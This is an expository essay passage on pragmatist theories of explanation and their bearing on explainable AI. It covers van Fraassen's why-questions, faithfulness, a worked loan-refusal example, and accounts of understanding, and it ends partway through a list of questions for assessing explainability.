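# Pragmatist accounts of explanation in explainable AI: how purpose and audience decide which explanation is best

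## What there is to explain about an AI system, and the methods for doing it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods for making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Banks use AI systems to screen loan applications and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis, but often no one can say in detail how the system gets from the data to its answer. Philosophers of science have studied explanation since the middle of the twentieth century. The pragmatists among them hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on the question, the audience and the purpose. Their view matters for XAI because its methods can yield several explanations of the same output, and someone has to choose which to use.

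### Accurate but opaque

Most of these systems come from machine learning. Their developers choose a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of writing the rules that turn an application into a decision. A training procedure then adjusts the weights step by step until the function's outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. The developers test the trained model on examples that were not used in training, and if it does well, they usually put it into service. None of these steps requires anyone to understand what the weights represent. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, not what they learn".

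A high test score does not show which computation produced it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features of the data and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change. For example, one classifier of animal photographs might use the animals and another the grass and snow behind them, and both would score alike on photographs with the usual backgrounds.

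Philosophers call this condition opacity. Most of them start from Paul Humphreys's definition, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies to neural networks. On this definition, a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if it is impossible, given the kind of being that person is, to know everything about the process that bears on what one can learn from it. Secrecy is a different problem, which a company can end by publishing its model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that complexity beyond human comprehension affects all users equally, so the company's own engineers are no better off.

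### Four things one might explain

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system may have quite different things in mind. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) sorts questions about machine learning by what needs explaining, which philosophers call the explanandum, and by what does the explaining, which they call the explanans.

The narrowest thing to explain is a single output, such as one applicant's low score. A developer or an auditor more often wants to understand the whole model, whether that means how its outputs depend on its inputs across all the cases it might be given or how its weights work together. A full account of the model would make separate explanations of single outputs unnecessary because, as Räz observes, it entails what the model would have produced for any other input. But nobody can take in such an account of a complicated model, so people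 rely on particular cases instead.

The training process also needs explaining. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish "prediction opacity", not knowing which patterns in the world a finished model encodes, from "learning opacity", not understanding how its weights developed. Training surprises designers even though they have full access to it. Stein and Raidl attribute this to the dynamics of training, in which small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, the updates involve feedback, and the whole course depends on the training data. They regard these properties as fundamental to how such systems learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. One puzzle about training, which Räz still considered unsolved in 2024, is why networks with very many weights for the size of their training set nevertheless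 do well on new cases.

The thing to be explained can also lie outside the system. A model represents some part of the world, and a researcher may study the model to learn about that part. Barez and colleagues give the example of chess or Go networks, which may find solutions that their developers did not anticipate and that people could learn from.

The explanans (what does the explaining) need not come from the same part of an AI system as the explanandum (what is explained). Räz argues that information about a model's internals may be relevant even to a refused applicant who has no interest in the internals for their own sake, because it may be what accounts for the refusal.

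### The families of methods

Most XAI methods are post-hoc: researchers train the model first and then apply a separate method to the finished product.

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods, and saliency maps do something similar for images by marking the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The scores indicate which inputs mattered but not how the model combined them, and different methods can produce substantially different scores for the same prediction.

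A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, usually the smallest such change. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution methods, excludes counterfactuals from its survey on the ground that they address a different question.

Example-based explanations use other cases to explain an output. Some methods present a prototype, a typical case that resembles the one at hand. Others, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes, identify the training examples that most influenced a prediction. This second kind traces behaviour back to the data without describing the computation in between.

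A surrogate model is a small, readable model that researchers fit to imitate an opaque one. It may imitate the original for all inputs or only for those near a particular input. LIME, an example of the second kind, fits a linear formula to the opaque model's outputs around a single input and takes the attribution scores from that formula.

Some developers avoid the problem by building a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using such models in high-stakes decisions, because post-hoc explanations of an opaque model are bound to be wrong somewhere. Readable models may be less accurate, but Räz cites results suggesting that they do about as well as opaque ones on data in tables, such as credit records. He concludes that anyone who accepts those results should prefer readable models.

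Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. Researchers look for components that respond to a recognisable concept, then switch them off or alter them and check whether the output changes as expected. Barez and colleagues judge that this work supports stronger claims than the other families of methods do, but that it requires a lot of labour and computing and its results are often incomplete.

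### One refusal, two explanations

Creditors in the United States must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal, a duty that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use as their test case. Imagine a lender under such a duty whose model is simple enough to work through by hand. It gives every applicant a score:

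z = 1.0 + 0.05 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands and the debt ratio is in per cent. The lender approves the loan when z is at least 0. An applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment. That makes z = 1.0 + 2.0 − 2.7 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the lender refuses the loan.

Attributing the refusal to the inputs requires comparing the applicant with someone else. This example uses the average applicant, who has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30, 0.5 missed payments and a score of 1.3. The gap between the two scores is 1.8. Multiplying the difference in each input by that input's weight in the formula gives its share of the gap.

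| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the gap | Value that alone would secure approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 50 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 45 | 30 | −0.9 | about 36.6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −1.8, which is the whole gap, and the debt ratio accounts for half of it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a credit-score chart made in much the same way, by comparing an applicant with an average one. The chart's designers caution that it applies to one person and does not show how important a factor is across applicants.

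The last column of the table lists the counterfactuals. The applicant fell short by 0.5. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.05, so an income of 50 thousand would have been enough. A debt ratio about 8.4 points lower would also have been enough, as would a clean payment record, which would have raised z to 0.3.

Both explanations are true, and they give the applicant different information. According to the attribution scores, missed payments matter least of the three factors. But if the missed payment was the bank's clerical error, correcting it alone would reverse the decision, and nobody could tell this from the scores without also knowing the threshold. The counterfactuals don't show that the debt ratio did the most to set this applicant apart from the average one. The attribution also depends on whom the applicant is compared with, because that determines the contrast being explained.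 *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each declined applicant with dozens of people near the passing mark, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that refusal notices need this kind of comparison because applicants want to know why they were refused rather than approved.

In this model each input contributes independently. In many other models inputs interact, and the two kinds of explanation can then differ more. Attribution methods commonly handle interactions with the Shapley value, which switches the inputs one at a time from the reference person's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with a score for the risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together, while a past delinquency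 adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons on the notice.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can satisfy its audience and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions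 with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached them. Users' success is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Their approval is no evidence either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because it has to simplify, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

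Researchers can check an explanation of the loan model against its formula, but for a large network they depend on indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. Other tests alter the input, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that some standard tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

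The loan model shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose the lender names the debt ratio as the sole reason for the refusal. One test removes the named input by replacing it with the average value, 30. The score rises to 0.4, which means approval, so the explanation passes. Another test keeps the named input and sets all the others to their averages to see whether the refusal remains. The score is again 0.4, so the explanation fails. Relative to these averages, the debt ratio was necessary for the refusal but not sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that all explanations must be faithful to the model, but that exactly what an explanation claims about the model depends partly on its use.

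### The pragmatist claim and its rival

On a pragmatist account, we can't say which explanation of the refusal is better until we know who is asking and why. An applicant who hopes to reapply needs to know what to change, while an analyst at the bank may want to know how this applicant differed from the usual customer. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) bases a design procedure on the same idea, that explanations are "always for someone, about something".

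The rival view is that the same explanation is best for everyone who asks. Its classic source is the philosopher Carl Hempel, who set out his theory with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument whose premises state general laws and particular conditions, and whose conclusion is the event to be explained. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, he defined explanation by its logical form and the truth of its premises, and held that philosophical analysis cannot determine whether an explanation has any practical value. In the loan case, the formula, the threshold and the applicant's three figures together imply the refusal. A follower of Hempel can say that this derivation is the explanation, and that the attribution and the counterfactuals are extracts from it that suit different listeners.

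Pragmatists claim that even after someone has stated in full what needs explaining, whether an answer explains it still depends on the interests and context of the people involved. Traditional theories can accept the weaker claims that our interests select the question and that people differ in what they find illuminating. Hempel never denied the latter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* warns against treating this truism as support for pragmatism.

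## Explanations as answers to why-questions

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the most influential pragmatist account, takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, whereas Hempel took it to be an argument. On van Fraassen's view, a statement is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a daughter only in relation to a parent. Which question someone is asking depends on the context. Explanation is therefore a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and van Fraassen thinks earlier philosophers went wrong by leaving out the context.

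### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

The same words can express several why-questions, and in van Fraassen's theory the context settles which one a speaker has asked by fixing three factors. The topic is the proposition that the speaker takes to be true and wants explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the speaker wants, such as a cause, a motive or a function. Van Fraassen identifies the question with the three together:

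Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

Here P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation.

The stressed word in "Why did Adam eat the apple?" indicates the contrast class. With the stress on "Adam", the speaker wants to know why Adam, and not Eve, ate it. With the stress on "apple", the alternative may be a pear, and with the stress on "eat", it may be throwing the apple away. Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a warped conductor in a power station. An engineer who asks why it warped may want to know which events led to the warping, such as moisture in a switch. If everyone knows those events, the engineer may want to know the standing condition that gave them this effect, such as a magnetic field. Someone who mistakes the warp for part of the design may want to know what it is for.

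A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it asserts that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A is a reason of the requested kind, meaning that A bears R to P and X. It doesn't imply any deeper connection in nature. Suppose someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. If they want to know what led up to it, "because the milkman's clatter woke me" is an answer. If they want a motive, the clatter isn't one, and van Fraassen would say that he had no real reason and got up from habit.

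It follows that a why-question presupposes that:

- its topic is true;
- no other member of its contrast class is true;
- at least one true proposition bears the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class.

Whether the question arises in a conversation depends on K, the theories and facts that the participants accept. K must imply that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and it must be consistent with the question having a true answer. K need not contain that answer or imply that one exists.

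If a question does not arise, the right response is to reject it and say what is wrong with it. Wesley Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of asking why someone murdered Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader. Salmon knew only that Hoffa had disappeared, so for him the question did not arise. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, works through a medical case that had troubled Hempel's theory. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and few of them do. If John has it, his syphilis explains why he fell ill and his brothers, who did not have syphilis, did not. But if someone asks why John fell ill rather than other people with untreated syphilis, medicine has no answer, and under van Fraassen's theory we should reject the question. Salmon, otherwise a critic of the theory, finds no fault with this treatment.

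### Grading the answers

A direct answer may still be a poor one. Van Fraassen grades answers in three ways, but says he is less confident about this part of his theory.

One test is how probable A is in the light of K. An answer that K implies to be false drops out at once.

Another criterion is how far A favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class. But K already includes the topic, which therefore has a probability of 1 that no answer could raise. Van Fraassen therefore judges the answer against only a part of K, which he calls K(Q). This part contains general theory and some further facts, but nothing that implies the topic. He concedes that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose it, and he leaves the choice to the context. An answer gets the highest marks if, together with K(Q), it implies that the topic is true and its alternatives false. Otherwise, its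 marks depend on how it redistributes the probabilities among them.

An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand alternatives and asks why the first, E₁, came about. Before the answer, E₁ and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share 0.01. The answer lowers the probability of E₁ to 0.090. The figures he prints for the rivals are too small for the total to reach 1, but the point still holds if the 999 rivals share the remaining 0.91 equally, which gives each about 0.0009. E₁ was only as likely as nine of its rivals before the answer, and is now about a hundred times as likely as any rival. By contrast, "someone sprayed it with defoliant" does not explain why a plant is alive, because the spraying shifts probability from the topic to its rival, death.

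The last test compares the answer with other answers to the same question. Another answer may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make the first one irrelevant. Van Fraassen's example is a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. The department Janet applied to explains her rejection better than her sex does, because once we know that she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining the three tests and doubts that one would be worth having.

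### One refusal, several questions

In the earlier example, the lender's model refused an applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment. The applicant scored −0.5 and needed at least 0. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and not that person?" The topic is that the lender refused this applicant, and the contrast class adds the alternative that it refused the other person. We can take the relevance relation to pick out differences between the two people's figures that affect the score.

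| The other person | Income, debt ratio, missed payments | Score | What explains the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour | 40, 45, 0 | 0.3 | The missed payment |
| An applicant with less debt | 40, 30, 1 | 0.4 | The debt ratio |
| The average applicant | 50, 30, 0.5 | 1.3 | All three figures |
| An applicant with more debt | 40, 55, 0 | −0.3 | Nothing: the question does not arise |

If the question is why the applicant was refused when the neighbour was approved, only the missed payment explains the difference. Suppose K(Q) contains the formula, the threshold and the two figures that the applicant and the neighbour share. Adding that the applicant missed a payment and the neighbour did not then implies one refusal and one approval, so this answer rates highest. The debt ratio took 2.7 points off the applicant's score, far more than the missed payment did, but it took the same 2.7 off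 the neighbour's. If the comparison is with the applicant with less debt, both missed a payment, and only the debt ratio explains the refusal. The applicant with more debt was also refused, so a question that assumes that applicant was approved is mistaken, and the lender should correct it instead of answering it.

A follower of Hempel can accept all of this, because once the comparison is fixed and the question is about differences that affect the score, the formula determines the answer. Van Fraassen's theory goes further because the relevance relation can vary even when the topic and the contrast are fixed. The applicant might want to know which figures made the difference, how training produced a weight of 0.8 for missed payments, or what the bank hopes to achieve by counting them. The formula determines only the first answer.

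### Working out the contrast that nobody stated

Most people who ask why something happened don't say what alternative they have in mind. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) begins with this story and cites Tim Miller's 2019 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which searched the social sciences for lessons about explaining intelligent systems. Miller thought the most important lesson might be that explanations are contrastive. Earlier experiments had also found that people who explain why an item belongs to one category implicitly compare that category with another, and that the comparison affects what they learn.

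Besch and Gerstenberg wanted to know how a listener identifies the intended contrast, which psychologists call the foil. They recruited 200 people in the United States and showed them 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios. In one story, Frank would like cooler air, and Sally opens the window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose from three options what the questioner had meant. Three other groups read the same stories. One chose what could happen next, without knowing the outcome. The other two knew the outcome; one chose the alternative closest to it, and the other chose what could have happened instead.

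Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the outcome changes which alternatives come to mind. Before anyone acts, Frank seems likely to do something about the heat. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural contrast is that she could have turned on the air conditioning. This supports van Fraassen's view that listeners use the context to fill in the contrast class. However, some of the match is unsurprising, because "what could have happened instead" is so close in meaning to the question about the foil. The evidence is also limited because participants chose from ready-made options and every story was about a person's action.

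Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the tasks to four language models, sampling each model 50 times per story in each condition. They compared each model's most frequent choice of foil with the most frequent human choice. Llama-3.1-70B matched the human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from guessing among three options. People's judgements about what else could have happened predicted their individual foil choices much better than a baseline that treated the three options as equally likely. None of the three kinds of judgement beat that baseline in predicting the language models' own choices. The newest of the four models, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, so stronger models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people who ask a chatbot why something happened to state the contrast explicitly.

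### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen's stronger claim is about relevance, and he defends it with a puzzle for Hempel's theory. The height of a tower, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics together imply the length of the tower's shadow. The length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same laws also imply the height of the tower. Both derivations fit Hempel's definition, but most people would say that only the first explains anything. The same problem arises in the loan model. The formula, the score of −0.5, the income and the missed payment together imply a debt ratio of 45, but the score does not explain the applicant's debts.

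Many philosophers attribute this asymmetry to causation, since the tower causes the shadow and causes explain their effects. Van Fraassen attributes it to the kind of reason that people usually want in such a context, and he infers that a different context could reverse it. In his illustrative story, a guest having tea on a French nobleman's terrace complains about the long shadow of a tower. The nobleman, the Chevalier, says that he built it in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old, and the shadow's length follows from that height, the sun and the laws of optics. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the tower stands where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be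 that high. Van Fraassen holds that in her account the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

Salmon objects that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, and that this desire came before the tower. Philip Kitcher adds, in Cani's summary, that the original puzzle was about a derivation from the shadow, the sun and optics alone, whereas the story includes an intention as a further premise. Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that the story does not solve the original puzzle, and holds that van Fraassen reinterpreted it. The critics are right, because although the story shows that a listener may want a purpose instead of a mechanism, the purpose is itself a cause of the tower, so this is not a case of an effect explaining its cause.

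### The objection from astrology

Kitcher and Salmon's main objection, from 1987, is that the theory lets in far too many explanations. It runs as follows:

1. An answer "because A" is relevant to a question exactly when A bears the question's relation R to its topic and contrast class.
2. The formal theory puts no restriction on R, and formally a relation is just a set of ordered pairs.
3. So for any true propositions A and P, there is a relation that links A to P and its contrast class and links nothing else.
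4. If R is that relation, and people accept that P is true and its alternatives false, then the question "Why P?" arises and "because A" is its only direct answer.
5. Any true A can also be an indispensable part of an answer that gets the highest marks on van Fraassen's own tests.
6. So almost any truth can explain almost any other.

In their example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class contains his dying on each other day of that year and his surviving the year. The relevance relation is astral influence, and the answer is a true description of the sky at the time of his birth. Salmon applies the three tests. Astronomical records make the description practically certain. An ingenious astrologer can derive from it that Kennedy was sure, or very likely, to die on that day. In the astrologer's view, no other answer is more probable, favours the topic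 more strongly or makes this one irrelevant.

The obvious repair is to presuppose also that R is a genuine relevance relation. Salmon points out that someone must then say which relations are genuine, which was the problem for the older theories too. Logical implication is not enough. If every member of a school board is bald and Horace is a member, it follows that Horace is bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. Raising the probability is not enough either if the probabilities are personal, because for a sincere believer in astrology, Kennedy's horoscope does raise the probability that he would die on that date.

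According to the abstract of Kitcher and Salmon's paper, repairing the account by restricting the relation would also force van Fraassen to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable phenomena. He denies this in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of his 1980 book, *The Scientific Image*. There he counts explanatory power as a reason to use a theory but not as an extra reason to believe it, and he notes that Newton put forward his theory of gravity while declining to explain what causes gravity.

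### Accepted science as the limit

In the 1990s, Alan Richardson replied that the critics had overlooked a restriction that van Fraassen states outright. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) develop this reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and the asker's interests then select among them. Astral influence is not a candidate in modern science, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do. Kitcher and Salmon knew the passage, but according to Lloyd and Anderson they applied it only to grading answers, even though it already limits which questions deserve an answer.

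This is a fair reading of van Fraassen's book, and it deals with the Kennedy example, but the formal theory still needs amending. Science can show that the stars had no influence on Kennedy's death, but it can't show that A falls outside a set defined to contain it. The artificial relation in step 3 therefore passes van Fraassen's official test for when a question arises, and only the added restriction excludes it.

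The restriction also makes relevance depend on what a community believes. Lloyd and Anderson accept that people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. Cani sees no problem with astrology explaining things wherever it is accepted science. Salmon wants to say that astrology never explained anything, whatever people believed.

### Railton's ideal explanatory text

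Salmon makes this point using Peter Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). Railton describes an ideal explanatory text for every event that gives a complete account of the causes and laws that led to it, with all the mechanisms, at every level of detail. Nobody could write such a text, which might be infinitely long. On his view, science aims to be able in principle to supply any part of it that someone wants. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about what the text contains. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives a small but central part of the text, and a physics textbook gives much more.

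Whether a statement carries such information does not depend on whether anybody recognises it. According to Salmon, facts determine what is relevant, while people's interests determine what is salient, meaning which part of the text to bring out. Kennedy's horoscope did not explain his death, even to believers, because it matches nothing in the text about his death.

Railton's proposal relies on a measure of information that he hasn't worked out, and he accepts trivial remarks, such as that the ideal text has more than a hundred words, as minimally explanatory. Lloyd and Anderson object that the ideal text serves no purpose, because we can't consult it and our only guide to what it contains is current science, which van Fraassen's theory already uses. They conclude that the two accounts agree about when to reject a question, what to answer and how to grade the answer, and differ only over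 metaphysics.

The agreement is not quite complete. In one of Railton's examples, a herbicide cuts a weed's chance of surviving the day from 0.9999 to 0.05, but the weed survives. Railton counts the spraying as part of the explanation because it was part of the process the plant went through. For van Fraassen, as with the defoliant, the spraying does nothing to explain why the plant is alive rather than dead. Railton replies to such contrastive questions that if the outcome was a matter of chance, there is no reason why it went one way rather than the other.

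Railton and Salmon have the better case on the main issue, at least for AI systems. Accepted science can limit what counts as relevant only where it covers the subject. It does for the loan model, because the formula is known. For a large neural network, there is no accepted list of the factors that matter, and the purpose of the research is to find them. Someone who names the wrong factor is mistaken even if every expert would have named the same one. Pragmatists can concede this without giving up much. Van Fraassen resists objective relevance because he doesn't want to commit science to truths about things no one can observe, such as atoms. But a network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with access can change them and see how the output changes. Cani also argues that a pragmatic theory of explanation is compatible with realism about science.

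But the lender can't work out from the ideal text alone what to say to the applicant. Railton ranks answers by how much of the text they convey, so the whole formula ranks above "you missed a payment". Yet the missed payment is a complete answer for an applicant who wants to know why the neighbour got the loan. Railton himself says that a good explainer would fit the information to the needs of the occasion. The lender therefore has to use the applicant's question to choose among the answers that are true of the model.

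## Explaining as an act that gives an audience understanding

The answer "you missed a payment" may confuse an applicant who has repaid every loan on time and doesn't know that the lender also counts phone bills. Van Fraassen uses his tests to evaluate the answer itself, while other pragmatists start with the people who give and receive it. They treat explaining as something one person does to help another understand.

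### Achinstein's act of explaining

Peter Achinstein developed this view in 1983. He classes explaining as an illocutionary act, which is something a speaker does in saying something, such as taking on a commitment by making a promise. A speaker who explains is trying to produce understanding. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2022) quotes his definition. Slightly simplified, the definition is that a speaker explains q by uttering u if the speaker intends u to make q understandable by giving the audience the knowledge that u expresses a correct answer to the question Q.

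Explaining differs from merely answering because the speaker intends to make the listener understand. If a friend asks how you are, "fine" is an answer. In Sovrano and Vitali's example, you turn this into an explanation by adding that you had been afraid of a positive COVID test, because you are then trying to make your friend understand how you are. Achinstein does not require the answer to name a cause, since in some contexts the listener needs to see a logical connection instead. The context may also supply what he calls instructions, which are rules the answer must follow. One such rule could be the American requirement that lenders give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. A speaker may leave out whatever the listener already knows, so "the phone bill" can be enough for an applicant who knows how the lender scores people.

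Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs in order to explain something properly. In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk imagines a creationist who teaches a university course on evolution. She believes none of the theory, but she presents it accurately and her students come to understand it. On Gaszczyk's simplified statement of Achinstein's view, she explains evolution properly because she intends her students to understand it. John Turri requires speakers to understand the subject, and by his standard she does not explain it properly. A program that prints attribution scores has neither understanding nor intentions in the ordinary sense, so on Achinstein's definition the explainer would have to be whoever set the program up to inform applicants.

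Achinstein concludes that every explanation is pragmatic. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* argues that he has not undermined Hempel's distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanation. Hempel knew that people explain things to one another, but he wanted a concept of scientific explanation that didn't depend on who was asking. As Faye (2019) recalls in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, Hempel compared this concept to that of mathematical proof, since a proof is valid whether or not students can follow it. Achinstein's definition leaves room for Hempel's view because it requires the speaker to offer a correct answer, and an answer might be correct whoever is listening. The definition therefore shows that explaining needs an audience, but not that the audience helps determine which facts are explanatory.

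### Potochnik's vampire bats

Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), argues that the audience helps determine which explanation is best. She starts from Carl Craver's observation that we use the verb "explain" in several ways. When salt settles at the bottom of a beaker, we can say that the solution's saturation explains why no more dissolves, that a solubility graph explains it, or that a chemist explains it to her students. Craver thinks the facts about the solution come first and that communication is "downstream". Michael Strevens agrees, and compares a philosopher who studies communication to an astronomer who studies the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly. For David Lewis, the explanation of an event is the whole truth about its causal history, much like Railton's ideal text, and speakers pass on parts of it.

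Potochnik accepts that an explanation must depict what is responsible for the outcome. But many things are responsible for any outcome, so someone has to choose among them. In her example, vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats that have not. Suppose biologists ask why the bats share food selectively rather than not at all. One answer is reciprocal altruism. A bat that misses a meal may starve, so bats that shared did better in the long run because others later shared with them. Another answer describes how the habit spreads, perhaps through genes or because young bats learn it from parents who share. Both answers address the same fact and the same contrast. But researchers who want to know what natural selection contributed will not regard the second as an answer, and researchers who study inheritance will not regard the first as one.

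The audience also affects how much detail each fact gets. To explain reciprocal altruism, biologists model the costs and benefits of sharing in detail and assume that offspring inherit the habit. To explain inheritance, they reduce those costs and benefits to a single number.

Van Fraassen would say that the two groups have different relevance relations in mind, and Potochnik agrees with him that contrast classes are only one way in which context matters. She goes further in her reply to Lewis, where she says that an explanation combining both answers would be worse for either group than its own answer. She thinks it would be long-winded and also wrong, because including the details of inheritance would suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on them, which it doesn't.

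This last step is hard to accept, because a combined account that specified exactly which result depends on which facts would imply nothing false. Potochnik says that a full defence would need claims about explanation that she leaves open. But her argument matters for XAI even without this step, because a complete account of a large neural network would be too much for any audience to take in.

### Understanding as the ability to draw inferences

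If explanations are supposed to produce understanding, we need to know what understanding is before we can judge their quality. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes earlier proposals, including Achinstein's and Potochnik's, as "programmatic and informal", and develops a formal theory with tools from cognitive science.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, take their account of understanding from Henk de Regt, Daniel Wilkenfeld and other philosophers who connect understanding with the ability to draw inferences. Suppose someone has read in a textbook that the hard disk stores programs and that overheating damages components. If their computer stops working and they can't work out that the disk may have failed, or that they should look for the cause of any overheating, we would hesitate to say that they understand computers, however many facts they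 can recite.

Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. In another of Nyrup and Robinson's examples, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When the fridge breaks down, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. He hasn't forgotten anything, but the purpose is now to repair the fridge, and Jill can draw the inferences that a repair requires.

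Wilkenfeld concludes that an explanation is whatever produces the right kind of understanding in the right circumstances. It may cite a law, a cause or a function, but its form isn't what makes it an explanation. The understanding that the audience needs limits what can count as one.

This view is attractive for XAI partly because researchers can test abilities. People are poor judges of their own understanding. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which participants systematically overrated how well they understood everyday objects. They also object that some philosophical accounts, such as Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as the manipulation of mental representations, are hard to test because they describe what goes on inside a person's head. They propose looking instead at what people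 can do with a system, and sort these abilities into six groups: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. If an AI system ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant needs to understand one output, the hiring manager needs to understand how the system uses information about applicants, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to understand how the code produces the ranking.

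Being able to do something with a system may not be the same as understanding why it behaves as it does. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart lists grasping a correct explanation and being able to do something as different kinds of understanding. An experienced loan officer might predict the model's decisions from habit without knowing how it reaches them. On the inferential view, the officer understands the model well enough to warn applicants but not to repair it. That description seems reasonable, though it leaves open whether predicting from habit counts as understanding at all.

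### Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability

Nyrup and Robinson combine the two ideas. A good explanation is an act of communication that gives its audience the information they need to draw the inferences their purpose requires. Their definition of explainability has five variables:

- C, the conversation in which someone claims that a thing is or isn't explainable;
- P, the phenomenon, which may be a whole system, a model or a single prediction;
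- S, the explainer, who may be a person or an automatic explanation generator;
- A, the audience;
- the purposes that are salient in C.

Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to a context, which includes the purposes an explanation should serve. Something is explainable by a particular explainer to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that enables it to draw the inferences those purposes require. The purposes come from the conversation about explainability, and the audience need not share them. Nyrup and Robinson therefore insist that nobody can say how explainable a system is before specifying the audience and the purpose.

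They turn the definition into four questions for anyone who claims that a system is or isn't explainable:

1. Who is the audience, and for what purpose do they need to understand the system?
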